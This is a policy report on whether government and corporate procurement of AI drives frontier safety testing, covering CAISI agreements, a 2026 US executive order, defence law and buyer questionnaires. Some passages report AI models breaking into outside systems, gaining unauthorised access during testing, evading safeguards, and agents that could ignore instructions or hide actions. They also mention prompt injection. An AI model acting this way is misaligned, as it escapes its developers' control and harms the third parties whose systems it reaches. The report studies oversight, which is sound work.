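The European Union has model contractual clauses for AI that public bodies can choose to add to their contracts. A group of experts and public buyers supported by the European Commission updated the clauses in March 2025. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The high-risk version follows the requirements of the EU's AI Act on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

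These clauses require the supplier to test the system before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance and suited to its intended purpose. A hospital buying a system to sort emergency patients could learn how often it misjudges an urgent case, but not whether the underlying language model could help somebody plan a cyberattack, because that isn't the system's purpose. The EU addresses that risk through the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, whoever their customers are.

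British purchasing guidance is less demanding. Procurement policy note PPN 017, which took effect in February 2025, suggests that buyers ask bidders whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. The answers show whether a bidder uses AI, but not how the AI's developer tested it. The government's older *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) cover more, including impact assessments, data quality, explainability and monitoring after purchase. But they predate ChatGPT and were written mostly for systems that a supplier builds for one task, so their advice on testing concerns whether the system works for the buyer. Britain tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers and not as a condition of purchase.

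Japan's guideline on buying and using generative AI, which the government adopted in May 2025, comes a little closer to covering the developer's practices. Each ministry has a chief AI officer, and officials use checklists to choose suppliers and write contracts. The checklists cover the supplier's own AI governance and the service itself, including how it limits harmful output. Under the item on harmful output, an official could reasonably ask whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a question that none of California's three topics would prompt. But the answer would describe the service with its safeguards, and the guideline does not make frontier safety testing of the underlying model a condition of sale. The supplier who fills in the checklist may also be an integrator that has never seen the developer's test results.

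## Government testing of frontier models and its link to federal buying

Like Britain, the United States has a government office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. This office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department, and its early work had little to do with purchasing. In March 2026 it agreed to help GSA evaluate AI for federal agencies. In June the president ordered a second, partly secret scheme, in which security officials review the most capable models before release. Neither arrangement is a general condition of sale, but no other large buyer seems to have come closer to asking for frontier safety testing.

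### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, which in August 2024 announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, Tillipman notes, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

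The agreements allow tests before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI can therefore measure what the underlying model can do, which an agency's own tests under the GSA clause mostly can't show.

CAISI is not a regulator, so it can't demand access to a model or stop its release. Buyers may not see its findings. A week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while the government carried out the order. Testing continued internally.

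OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government tests 19 months before CAISI's agreement with GSA and almost two years before the June order. The first section counted tests that began before any buyer asked for them as evidence against purchasing as the cause of testing, and these two agreements seem to qualify. Developers had other reasons to sign. The government knows things about foreign hackers and weapons that they don't, and a developer that volunteers for tests has an argument against compulsory ones.

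### The memorandum with GSA

CAISI announced its memorandum of understanding with GSA on 18 March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI helps GSA evaluate models on GSA's USAi platform, and the two will develop methods for measuring "performance, security, and functionality" in federal staff's actual work. Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* (2026) also reports plans for common benchmarks, research with federal workers, guidelines and checklists.

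The "pre-deployment assessments" in the GSA memorandum take place before an agency starts using a model, which may have been on sale for months. Under its agreements with developers, CAISI does its pre-deployment testing earlier, before the developer releases the model.

CAISI's methods could help an agency that wants a chatbot to summarise appeals against refused benefits. The agency could measure how often the summaries omit a deadline, or test whether instructions hidden in a letter could hijack the chatbot. It would have no reason to test whether the same model helps people make a biological weapon, and the announced plans don't mention such a test.

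The memorandum could still matter later because of its reach. Bordoloi (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. If GSA added a question to a shared checklist about whether CAISI had tested the model for severe risks, around 40 agencies would be asking developers the same thing. Adding it would take GSA almost no effort. Developers with CAISI agreements could answer easily, so the pressure would fall mainly on those without them.

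### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The order doesn't require the developer to request a decision first. It also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that disagrees can't appeal under it.

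Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, so the public may wait longer. A separate provision directs the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Designating a model as covered is therefore a warning about its abilities, but it may also lead the government to help distribute it.

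The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. According to Tillipman, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders objected. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and kept the disclaimer. The disclaimer covers development, publication, release and distribution but doesn't mention purchasing, so an agency would not contradict it by refusing to buy a model that had skipped the review.

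### What the August deadline produced

The administration finished the framework on time, which an official confirmed on 3 August without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff presented it to companies at the White House the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

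Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework defines neither of those last two terms. Officials from several offices review each model, which the developer keeps in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The officials asked companies to submit models close to their final form.

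| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | CAISI and the developer | NSA director designates models; several offices review them |
| Main subject | National security risks | Cyber capability, with other risks undefined |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Models | Those of developers that sign | Closed models only |
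| What outsiders see | Public announcements; reporting on results reportedly halted | No published text, and a classified benchmark |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all sent people to discuss the framework, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the AI Now Institute also lists Microsoft as a participant. Sources disagree on how firmly the companies committed. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, whereas Campus Technology noted that the White House announced no agreements. Both may be right, since a company can accept a voluntary process without promising to submit any particular model.

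Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but didn't name the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In September, Axios found that companies were working largely from memory because officials hadn't let them scan or photograph the final text. Its sources still didn't know how to start a review or who would see their models. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government trusting companies to know when they are building one.

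At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its main points as independent audits and internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends). A board-level committee would review reports on those controls. These are process commitments, which an agency could turn into an attestation by asking bidders to certify that they keep them. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement.

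The general federal purchasing terms don't include either arrangement. GSA's clause, which took effect two and a half weeks after the Joint Commitment, gives the government the right to run its own tests but doesn't require the developer to have taken part in the NSA's review. It is unclear whether any individual solicitation or contract refers to the scheme, because agencies issue thousands of solicitations and some of the most likely buyers, such as the intelligence agencies, buy in secret.

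### Objections to the scheme

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules, has criticized the framework's secrecy. In a post that Nolan quotes, it argued that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only tech companies know its contents. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

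Tillipman accepts keeping the tests secret, since developers who could read the test questions or attack methods could train their models to do well on them. But she objects to hiding the standard as well. If an agency turned down a bidder because its model had not gone through the review, the bidder could challenge the solicitation's visible terms, but probably not the classified threshold behind them.

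She proposes instead to publish a common method, accredit outside assessors to apply it, and keep only the threat details in a classified annex. She would base the public standard at CAISI, which she concedes lacks the necessary money and legal backing. Publishing the standard seems right, at least for purchasing, because sellers need to be able to read the requirements they must meet to sell.

The scheme also has a narrow focus. The order's test would not cover a model that could help design a virus but was mediocre at hacking. In practice the most capable models tend to be strong at both, so the benchmark may still pick out most of the right ones. The narrow focus matters more for what reviewers look for. The reported wording, "national security risks", could include biological weapons, but nobody outside the process knows whether the reviewers test for them. CAISI's agreements with developers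 are broader and could fill the gap.

Loss of control gets even less attention. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, and one of them was unreleased. A review of nearly finished models in their last 30 days would probably have come too late to prevent that. One reported term limits employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan reads this as restricting the developer's own staff, which would affect internal use, a practice that SOC 2 and FedRAMP hardly address. The limit would last a month at most, though, and the framework has no process for reporting incidents to the public.

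Industry's main fear is that the review will become a licensing requirement in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". OpenAI's experience gives this fear some support, since the company postponed the launch of GPT-5.6 in June, before the framework existed, while officials assessed the model.

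Smaller developers worry that, because the framework leaves out open models, customers may come to prefer closed ones that look "government-approved". Tillipman stresses that a designation is a risk label, not a seal of approval. But a hospital manager comparing two products might easily mistake it for an endorsement, because only models with the most advanced abilities receive it. However, makers of open models avoid a review that could delay their releases, and some of their competitors would like to avoid it too.

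### Does a voluntary scheme become a condition of sale?

Tillipman predicts that purchasing will make the review compulsory because agency buyers can't assess a model's hacking ability themselves, and no official wants to have chosen the model that later causes a serious incident. So a developer that can point to a government review has an advantage, even if no solicitation requires one. She describes three ways that advantage could become a minimum condition: informal preference, formal executive rules, and a statute. Events since June allow a first test of each.

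Besides giving companies an evaluation advantage for participating in testing, an agency can informally count participation when judging whether a company is fit to hold a contract. This needs no new rule, and there is some evidence for it. In May, *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) described federal contracts as the administration's current means of influence over developers. After the August meeting, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that tech giants were pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". OpenAI had promised within days of the order to give the government early access.

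Two cases fit the prediction badly. Anthropic had let the government test its models since 2024, and the Pentagon still excluded it over two limits on use, so taking part doesn't guarantee a sale. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so federal sales can't be worth much to it by comparison, yet it attended the August meeting and signed the September commitment. It more likely wants to prevent legislation or stay on good terms with the administration, and the other developers probably share these motives. A developer losing a federal sale for declining a review would be much better evidence that purchasing pressures developers to take part, but no such case is publicly known.

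The order against "woke" AI took about ten months to become a contract clause at the Energy Department, so the absence of a clause on frontier testing six months after the June order is weak evidence that none will follow. But unlike the "woke" AI order, the June order gives OMB no task on purchasing, so a testing clause would require a further instruction.

The framework's design would also make it hard to turn into a purchasing requirement, because a public rule can't easily require compliance with an unpublished text. The rule could require only that bidders had taken part in the framework, which developers of open models apparently can't do. A strict requirement might therefore exclude suppliers the government wants, such as Nvidia, which publishes the weights of its own models and was one of eight companies the Pentagon chose for its classified networks in May. Favoring closed models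 when scoring bids would avoid that problem but give smaller developers another reason to complain.

Tillipman's model for a statute is Section 508, the accessibility law. The FRONTIER Act, the best-known bill on frontier AI, would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework rather than work through what the government buys. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing models. According to Duball, Congress was at an impasse by the end of September and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

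Congress has been more willing to act on purchasing, and did so before the June order. A provision in the annual defence law concerns the security of AI that the Pentagon buys, and a bill from October 2026 would add to that provision.

### Section 1513 and the security of models

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover the cybersecurity and physical security of that technology, including model weights, software and data. Congress wanted the framework to build on existing standards, including NIST's and the CMMC programme, and to be strictest where the risk is greatest. It expected the Pentagon to then write the requirements into its contracts.

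Congress wanted a progress report by mid-June 2026, but it is unclear how far the Pentagon has got. The suspension of CMMC's outside assessments in July probably made progress harder, because it removed the most obvious way to check that a developer meets the new requirements.

The closest comparison is the security part of a frontier safety framework, where a developer commits to stronger protection as its models become more dangerous. In its 2025 standard, for example, Anthropic aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, from stealing the weights of models above a set level of risk. It did not promise to stop state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, or insiders with standing access to the systems that handle the weights. The company has since revised its framework.

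| Item | Section 1513 | Security part of a frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Pentagon acquires the AI | The model reaches a set capability |
| Theft | Exposure or theft of AI systems and data | Theft of weights is the central concern |
| Insiders | Risks from the contractor's workforce | Varies; Anthropic's 2025 standard left out the most privileged insiders |
| Tampering | Adversarial tampering and poisoned training data | Usually gets less attention than theft |
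| Supply chain | Counterfeit parts and other threats | Usually part of general security controls |
| Incidents | Monitoring and reporting | Mostly internal monitoring |
| Dangerous capabilities | No tests required | Tests determine how much security is needed |
| Who checks | Depends on the Pentagon's rules | Mostly the developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |

Section 1513 covers insiders and tampering more broadly than Anthropic's standard did. A developer that complied thoroughly might therefore have to protect its weights against its own senior engineers, which is expensive and slows down research. The section does not require testing for dangerous capabilities, so the Pentagon could buy a well-guarded model without asking what a thief could do with it. But a framework that is strictest where the risk is greatest needs some way to rank models, and the NSA's designation of covered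 models could provide one. That would connect the June scheme to defence contracts without any agency announcing a testing mandate. Nothing public suggests that the Pentagon plans this.

The October bill would require more reporting. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, if they meet other conditions. These companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to model weights, any theft or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules.

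Contractors would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the issue is material. They would also certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. A false certification could presumably expose them to liability under the False Claims Act. Like the GSA clause, the bill would require developers to disclose the problems they find but not to look for them. It is the only purchasing measure described here that directly requires information about models acting outside their developers' control, though it remains a proposal.

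A requirement to protect a model from theft is harder to confine to one customer than most security requirements. Even if the Pentagon's copy of a model sits on a separate network, a thief can steal the original from the developer's research computers, which SOC 2 reports and FedRAMP generally don't cover. If the Pentagon took section 1513 seriously, it would have to ask about those computers, and securing them would protect the model for every customer.

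The condition would still bind only developers that want the Pentagon's business. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Under a purchasing rule it remains a business decision, because a developer can decline the contract. Anthropic has already lost the Pentagon's classified work, so section 1513 now gives it little reason to change how it guards some of the world's most capable models.

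## Whether private buyers ask about frontier safety

The questionnaires that private buyers use, and the complaints they have made in public, are almost entirely about data and security. If these buyers wanted frontier safety testing, the leading developers would have good reason to provide it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026 about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous year. Together they are worth at least $2.5 billion a year, whereas Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years.

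### Questionnaires and standards written for AI

OpenAI and xAI have answered the Cloud Security Alliance's general cloud questionnaire. The Alliance also has one for AI, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which has 320 questions. A supplier can answer them itself or have an outside assessor do it. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the 247 controls, in 18 domains, on which the questionnaire is based. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the matrix gives separate roles to model developers, cloud providers and companies that build applications, so a buyer can tell which questions apply to the developer.

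Seventeen of the domains come from the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services and cover matters such as encryption, staff and data centres. The domain added for AI, model security, has 13 controls, about 5 per cent of the total. They cover tampering, unauthorised access, hidden instructions that hijack a model, and theft of the weights. As with section 1513, a supplier can meet these controls without testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

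The Alliance also publishes mappings between its matrix and other frameworks, including NIST's profile for generative AI, which lists help with chemical and biological weapons among its risks. The mapping shows which of the Alliance's controls are missing from NIST's documents. It doesn't show which of NIST's risks the Alliance's controls leave out, so a buyer could easily misread it and assume that a supplier that meets those controls has addressed the weapons risk.

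The *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's threat-sharing body, gives banks a vendor questionnaire with seven categories. AFME, a European bank trade association, reports that its members now require a generative AI risk assessment on top of their usual checks, however minor the AI feature is, so they question many suppliers about AI.

The standard that comes closest to frontier safety is AIUC-1, which the start-up AIUC wrote for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. One of its six domains is called Society, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two requirements there, guardrails against cyberattacks and guardrails against "catastrophic system misuse". Aguardic, which sells compliance software, interprets the second in *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls* as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear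 weapons. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1* lists seven requirements in the data and privacy domain, all mandatory.

Sorting the headings of the three instruments by subject gives these counts:

| Instrument | Headings | Data and security | Reliability | Governance, law and suppliers | Misuse | Severe risks or safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | 18 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
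| FS-ISAC questionnaire | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIUC-1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | One requirement, under misuse |

Counting headings can miss individual questions. For example, a bank could ask about weapons-related testing under FS-ISAC's heading on model training and validation, but that would go beyond the heading's obvious purpose of finding out whether the model works.

The AIUC-1 requirement on catastrophic misuse is also weaker than it sounds. A company must "implement or document" guardrails, so paperwork may be enough. The certificate covers particular agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance notes that a company with several usually starts with the riskiest. A certified customer service agent might refuse every question about nerve gas even though the model it runs on, built by another company, has never been tested for dangerous capabilities. More promisingly, AIUC-1 calls for a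 repository of model cards for major systems, which gives companies that build agents a reason to ask the model's developer for the model card.

### The cloud platforms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other developers' models, and each could set listing conditions for every developer on its platform. None is publicly known to require frontier safety testing or a frontier safety framework. Microsoft has come closest. In June 2025 it announced a safety ranking for the leaderboard its cloud customers use to compare models, based partly on a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons of mass destruction. The ranking gives developers some reason to care about their scores, but Microsoft can still sell models that rank badly.

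In 2026 the cloud platforms mostly passed a developer's conditions on to their customers. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applied to Claude on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. A Microsoft customer that didn't want its data stored had to open a separate subscription to use the new models, under Anthropic's terms. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the stored data stayed with the cloud provider.

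The platforms have commercial reasons not to be strict. They compete to offer the best models, and a developer they turned away would still sell its models elsewhere. Google's position is especially awkward because, Rijo reports, Anthropic has committed to spending about $121 billion on Google's cloud. With that much at stake, Google is unlikely to reject Anthropic's model over a missing test.

### Customers and the dropped pause

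Questionnaires show what buyers routinely ask. Another kind of evidence is how buyers respond when a developer weakens a safety commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause the training or release of a model if it lacked the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Judging by the table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the new approach includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. A customer that chose Anthropic for its promises about severe risks would have had good reason to complain about the change.

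No customer is publicly known to have objected, left or asked for new contract terms because of the change. But that year, more than 100 customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the Pentagon called it a supply chain risk, and more than 100 worked with it to replace its data retention rule. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company spent hundreds of hours with customers on the alternative, which it announced 12 weeks after the rule took effect. So large buyers know how to get Anthropic's attention and can make it change a safety practice.

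Anthropic's revenue also shows no sign of a customer protest. It rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, based on data from the expense-management company Ramp. The article presents rising cost as the issue most likely to turn those customers away.

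Growth this fast could easily hide the loss of customers who left in protest. Rijo reports that Anthropic's "net revenue retention" was about 900 per cent, which usually means that customers from a year earlier, including those that have since left, now spend nine times as much in total. If 100 customers had each spent $1 million, and ten then left in protest while the other 90 each raised their spending to $10 million, the total would be $900 million and net revenue retention would still be 900 per cent.

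The timing also makes the test hard to interpret. Anthropic's new policy took effect on the day that Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum, and the supply chain designation followed three days later. Customers who cared about safety may have respected Anthropic more for refusing the Pentagon, and this may have outweighed any disappointment about the pause. Many others probably never heard that the policy had changed.

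The most important difficulty is that a disappointed customer had no better developer to switch to. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Customers did have an alternative on data retention. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement for customer-controlled storage a month before Anthropic did. Competition can improve a practice when one developer offers better terms, but no leading developer was offering to pause alone.

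Revenue growth therefore can't show that customers didn't care. The comparison with data retention is better evidence, though it covers only public reactions. A few customers may have raised the pause privately, but there is no sign of the organised pressure that changed the retention rule.

### What Anthropic told investors about its customers

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results to the filing on 2 November. The law requires such filings to describe the risks that matter to investors, so this one is a good place to look for demands from large customers.

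The customer demands that reporters and commentators have highlighted from Anthropic's S-1 concern matters other than frontier safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, decide against them or seek extra contractual protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, closely reads the October version and notes that it also discusses the problems with data retention. Mowshowitz thinks these problems contributed to the slower growth in the third quarter, along with some unpopular models and a strong one from OpenAI. This is an informed guess, but it is at least plausible that buyers spent less because of a safety rule they disliked.

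Although Anthropic would not have to disclose a handful of complaints about its safety framework, it would probably have to disclose that many of its largest customers had threatened to leave. No such threat has been reported, which counts against the idea that those customers made frontier safety a condition of buying.

In the November version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, the point at which extra safety rules apply. Investors received this warning because securities law protects them, but no customer is publicly known to have a contract that would entitle it to the same warning.

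### Why buyers might not ask

**Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people other than the buyer.** If, to use invented figures, an inadequately tested model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion, the expected loss is $100 million. A bank that would bear a thousandth of the damage has an expected loss of $100,000, probably much less than the cost of moving its systems to another developer. Moving wouldn't protect the bank either, because everyone else could still use the model.

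The negotiations over data retention fit this explanation. The customers included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and a quarter of the 100 largest US companies. Anthropic says they wanted control over their own data. Wells Fargo said of the result, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Losing control of that data is a risk to the banks themselves. But Anthropic chose what to publish, so the banks may have asked for other things too.

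**Buyers can't easily judge the tests.** *72% of Banks Don't Know Which Vendors Use AI* (2026) reports a survey of financial institutions by Ncontracts, which sells risk management software. The survey found that 72 per cent were only partly aware of which suppliers use AI, and none was extremely confident about managing the risk. According to the article, most teams have one or two people for more than 300 suppliers. Even two people would have less than a day and a half per supplier per year, which is not enough to assess a test of whether a model could help make a virus. Both the survey and the article come from people with something to sell to these teams, but the staffing figures are believable.

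Buyers could rely on someone else's judgement, as they rely on an accountant's report. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but buyers may not see its findings.

**No standard wording exists.** This is the weakest explanation, since a buyer would need only a sentence or two asking the developer to confirm that it follows its published frontier safety framework and to give notice before weakening it. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, and AIUC-1 has wording on catastrophic misuse that a buyer could copy. A notice term in Anthropic's contracts would have required it to tell customers about the February change in advance.

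Private buyers may not ask about frontier safety because the answers are already public. A careful buyer can read a system card without sending a questionnaire, so not asking doesn't prove a lack of interest. Some companies may choose Anthropic partly because it publishes so much. This explanation fits the events of February less well, because customers who relied on a published commitment could have objected to losing it.

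### Why they might start

Insurance is the incentive with the most money behind it. AIUC offers insurance alongside its standard. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the company tests an agent and tries to make it misbehave, and the resulting score feeds into a policy designed with traditional insurers. The buyer chooses the three to five risks that worry it most. For ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, the policy covers false statements by the AI and data leaks. An insurer that pays for such failures has a reason to demand good tests for them, and AIUC's founders argue that their own exposure to losses keeps them honest in issuing certificates. At present, though, the traditional insurers carry the risk.

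This kind of insurance is poorly suited to catastrophes. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover one. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist expects a solution like the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that splits the cost of a nuclear accident between private insurers and the government. If the government shared the cost, it would have a strong reason to require frontier safety testing in return. That requirement would effectively be regulation, with insurers checking compliance. Without such a scheme, insurance will probably make agents more reliable but do little about biological weapons.

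At least in finance, legal liability could work much faster than persuading banks one at a time. AFME warns that a bank that skips its assessment of a supplier risks serious regulatory and financial consequences, which can extend to senior managers. Those managers therefore have a personal reason to ask whatever their regulators expect. If regulators added frontier safety to their guidance on suppliers, banks would soon raise it with every developer whose model they use, because their assessments cover even small AI features.

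Attacks by AI models have made some severe risks a direct concern for buyers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*, presented these incidents as a warning to banks. Such an attack can target a bank whether or not it is the developer's customer, so banks have an interest in how developers contain their models during testing.

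There is little evidence so far that buyers have made this interest a condition of purchase. Anthropic announced the new retention arrangement on 1 September, a month after its disclosure. The security chiefs of the largest US banks had helped design the arrangement, but none of the terms Anthropic described dealt with containment. The banks may have thought containment was a matter for the government, or they may have been too far into the negotiations to add it.

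The new arrangement does involve customers in detecting severe misuse. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it entered public beta in late November. Its automated alerts cover stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated firm must now find staff to handle the alerts. A bank that receives many false alarms will want to know how well the detection works, which is a question about the developer's safety methods. But a bank's security team may be a poor judge of whether an employee's biology questions are dangerous, and the arrangement doesn't require Anthropic's own experts to review them.

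Agents with wide access are the most likely reason for private buyers to ask more about frontier safety. A company that lets an agent move money or change software will suffer directly if the agent ignores its instructions, hides what it did or finds a way around its restrictions. Anthropic reports that its customers already want better monitoring of agents, as an extension of how they monitor their own staff. Those customers could easily go on to ask how the developer tested for such behaviour before release. These tests overlap with developers' tests for loss of control and, like other pre-release tests, would benefit all the model's users. Companies have no comparable reason to ask about biological weapons, which would mostly harm people outside the contract.

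## Developers that serve mainly consumers

Organisations provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so it had strong reason to listen to the customers who objected to its data retention rule. A developer that relies on individual subscribers or advertising loses much less when a bank or an agency stops buying. The calculation in the first section implies that such a developer should refuse most conditions that cost anything to meet. This prediction can be tested on four developers that sell little or no AI to organisations: xAI, Meta, Character.AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

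### How much each developer sells to organisations

An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said organisations provide roughly 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 customers each spend more than $100,000.

OpenAI used to be the obvious example of a consumer developer, but by revenue it no longer is. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business revenue had passed consumer revenue, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Consumers had brought in 60 per cent of revenue at the start of the year, and OpenAI had not expected business revenue to catch up until the end of 2026. In July consumer revenue grew 20 per cent from the month before and business revenue grew 32 per cent. At those rates,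 business revenue would catch up from a 60–40 split in a little over four months. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports that business revenue doubled in the third quarter, when total revenue passed $10 billion for the first time. Most ChatGPT users are still individuals with no negotiated contract.

xAI is harder to measure. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and reports it together with the social network X as one "AI segment", which had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that without X's older advertising business the segment would have produced only 6.7 per cent of SpaceX's revenue. About 117 million people use the Grok chatbot each month, and about 1.9 million pay for one of its own subscription plans (Social Media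 Today gives both figures). Neither number says how much xAI earns from organisations, and SpaceX doesn't seem to publish that.

A split for 2026 could also mislead, because the segment now has one very large business customer. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, nearly five times the segment's 2025 revenue. Anthropic is renting chips to run its own models, so it has no reason to ask how xAI tests Grok.

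Meta earns about 98 per cent of its revenue from advertising. Its advertisers are organisations, but they are buying people's attention rather than a model. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, earns its revenue from subscriptions and advertising and has no known product for organisations.

### xAI and the buyers who came back

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X. Six days later the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar awards to Anthropic and Google.

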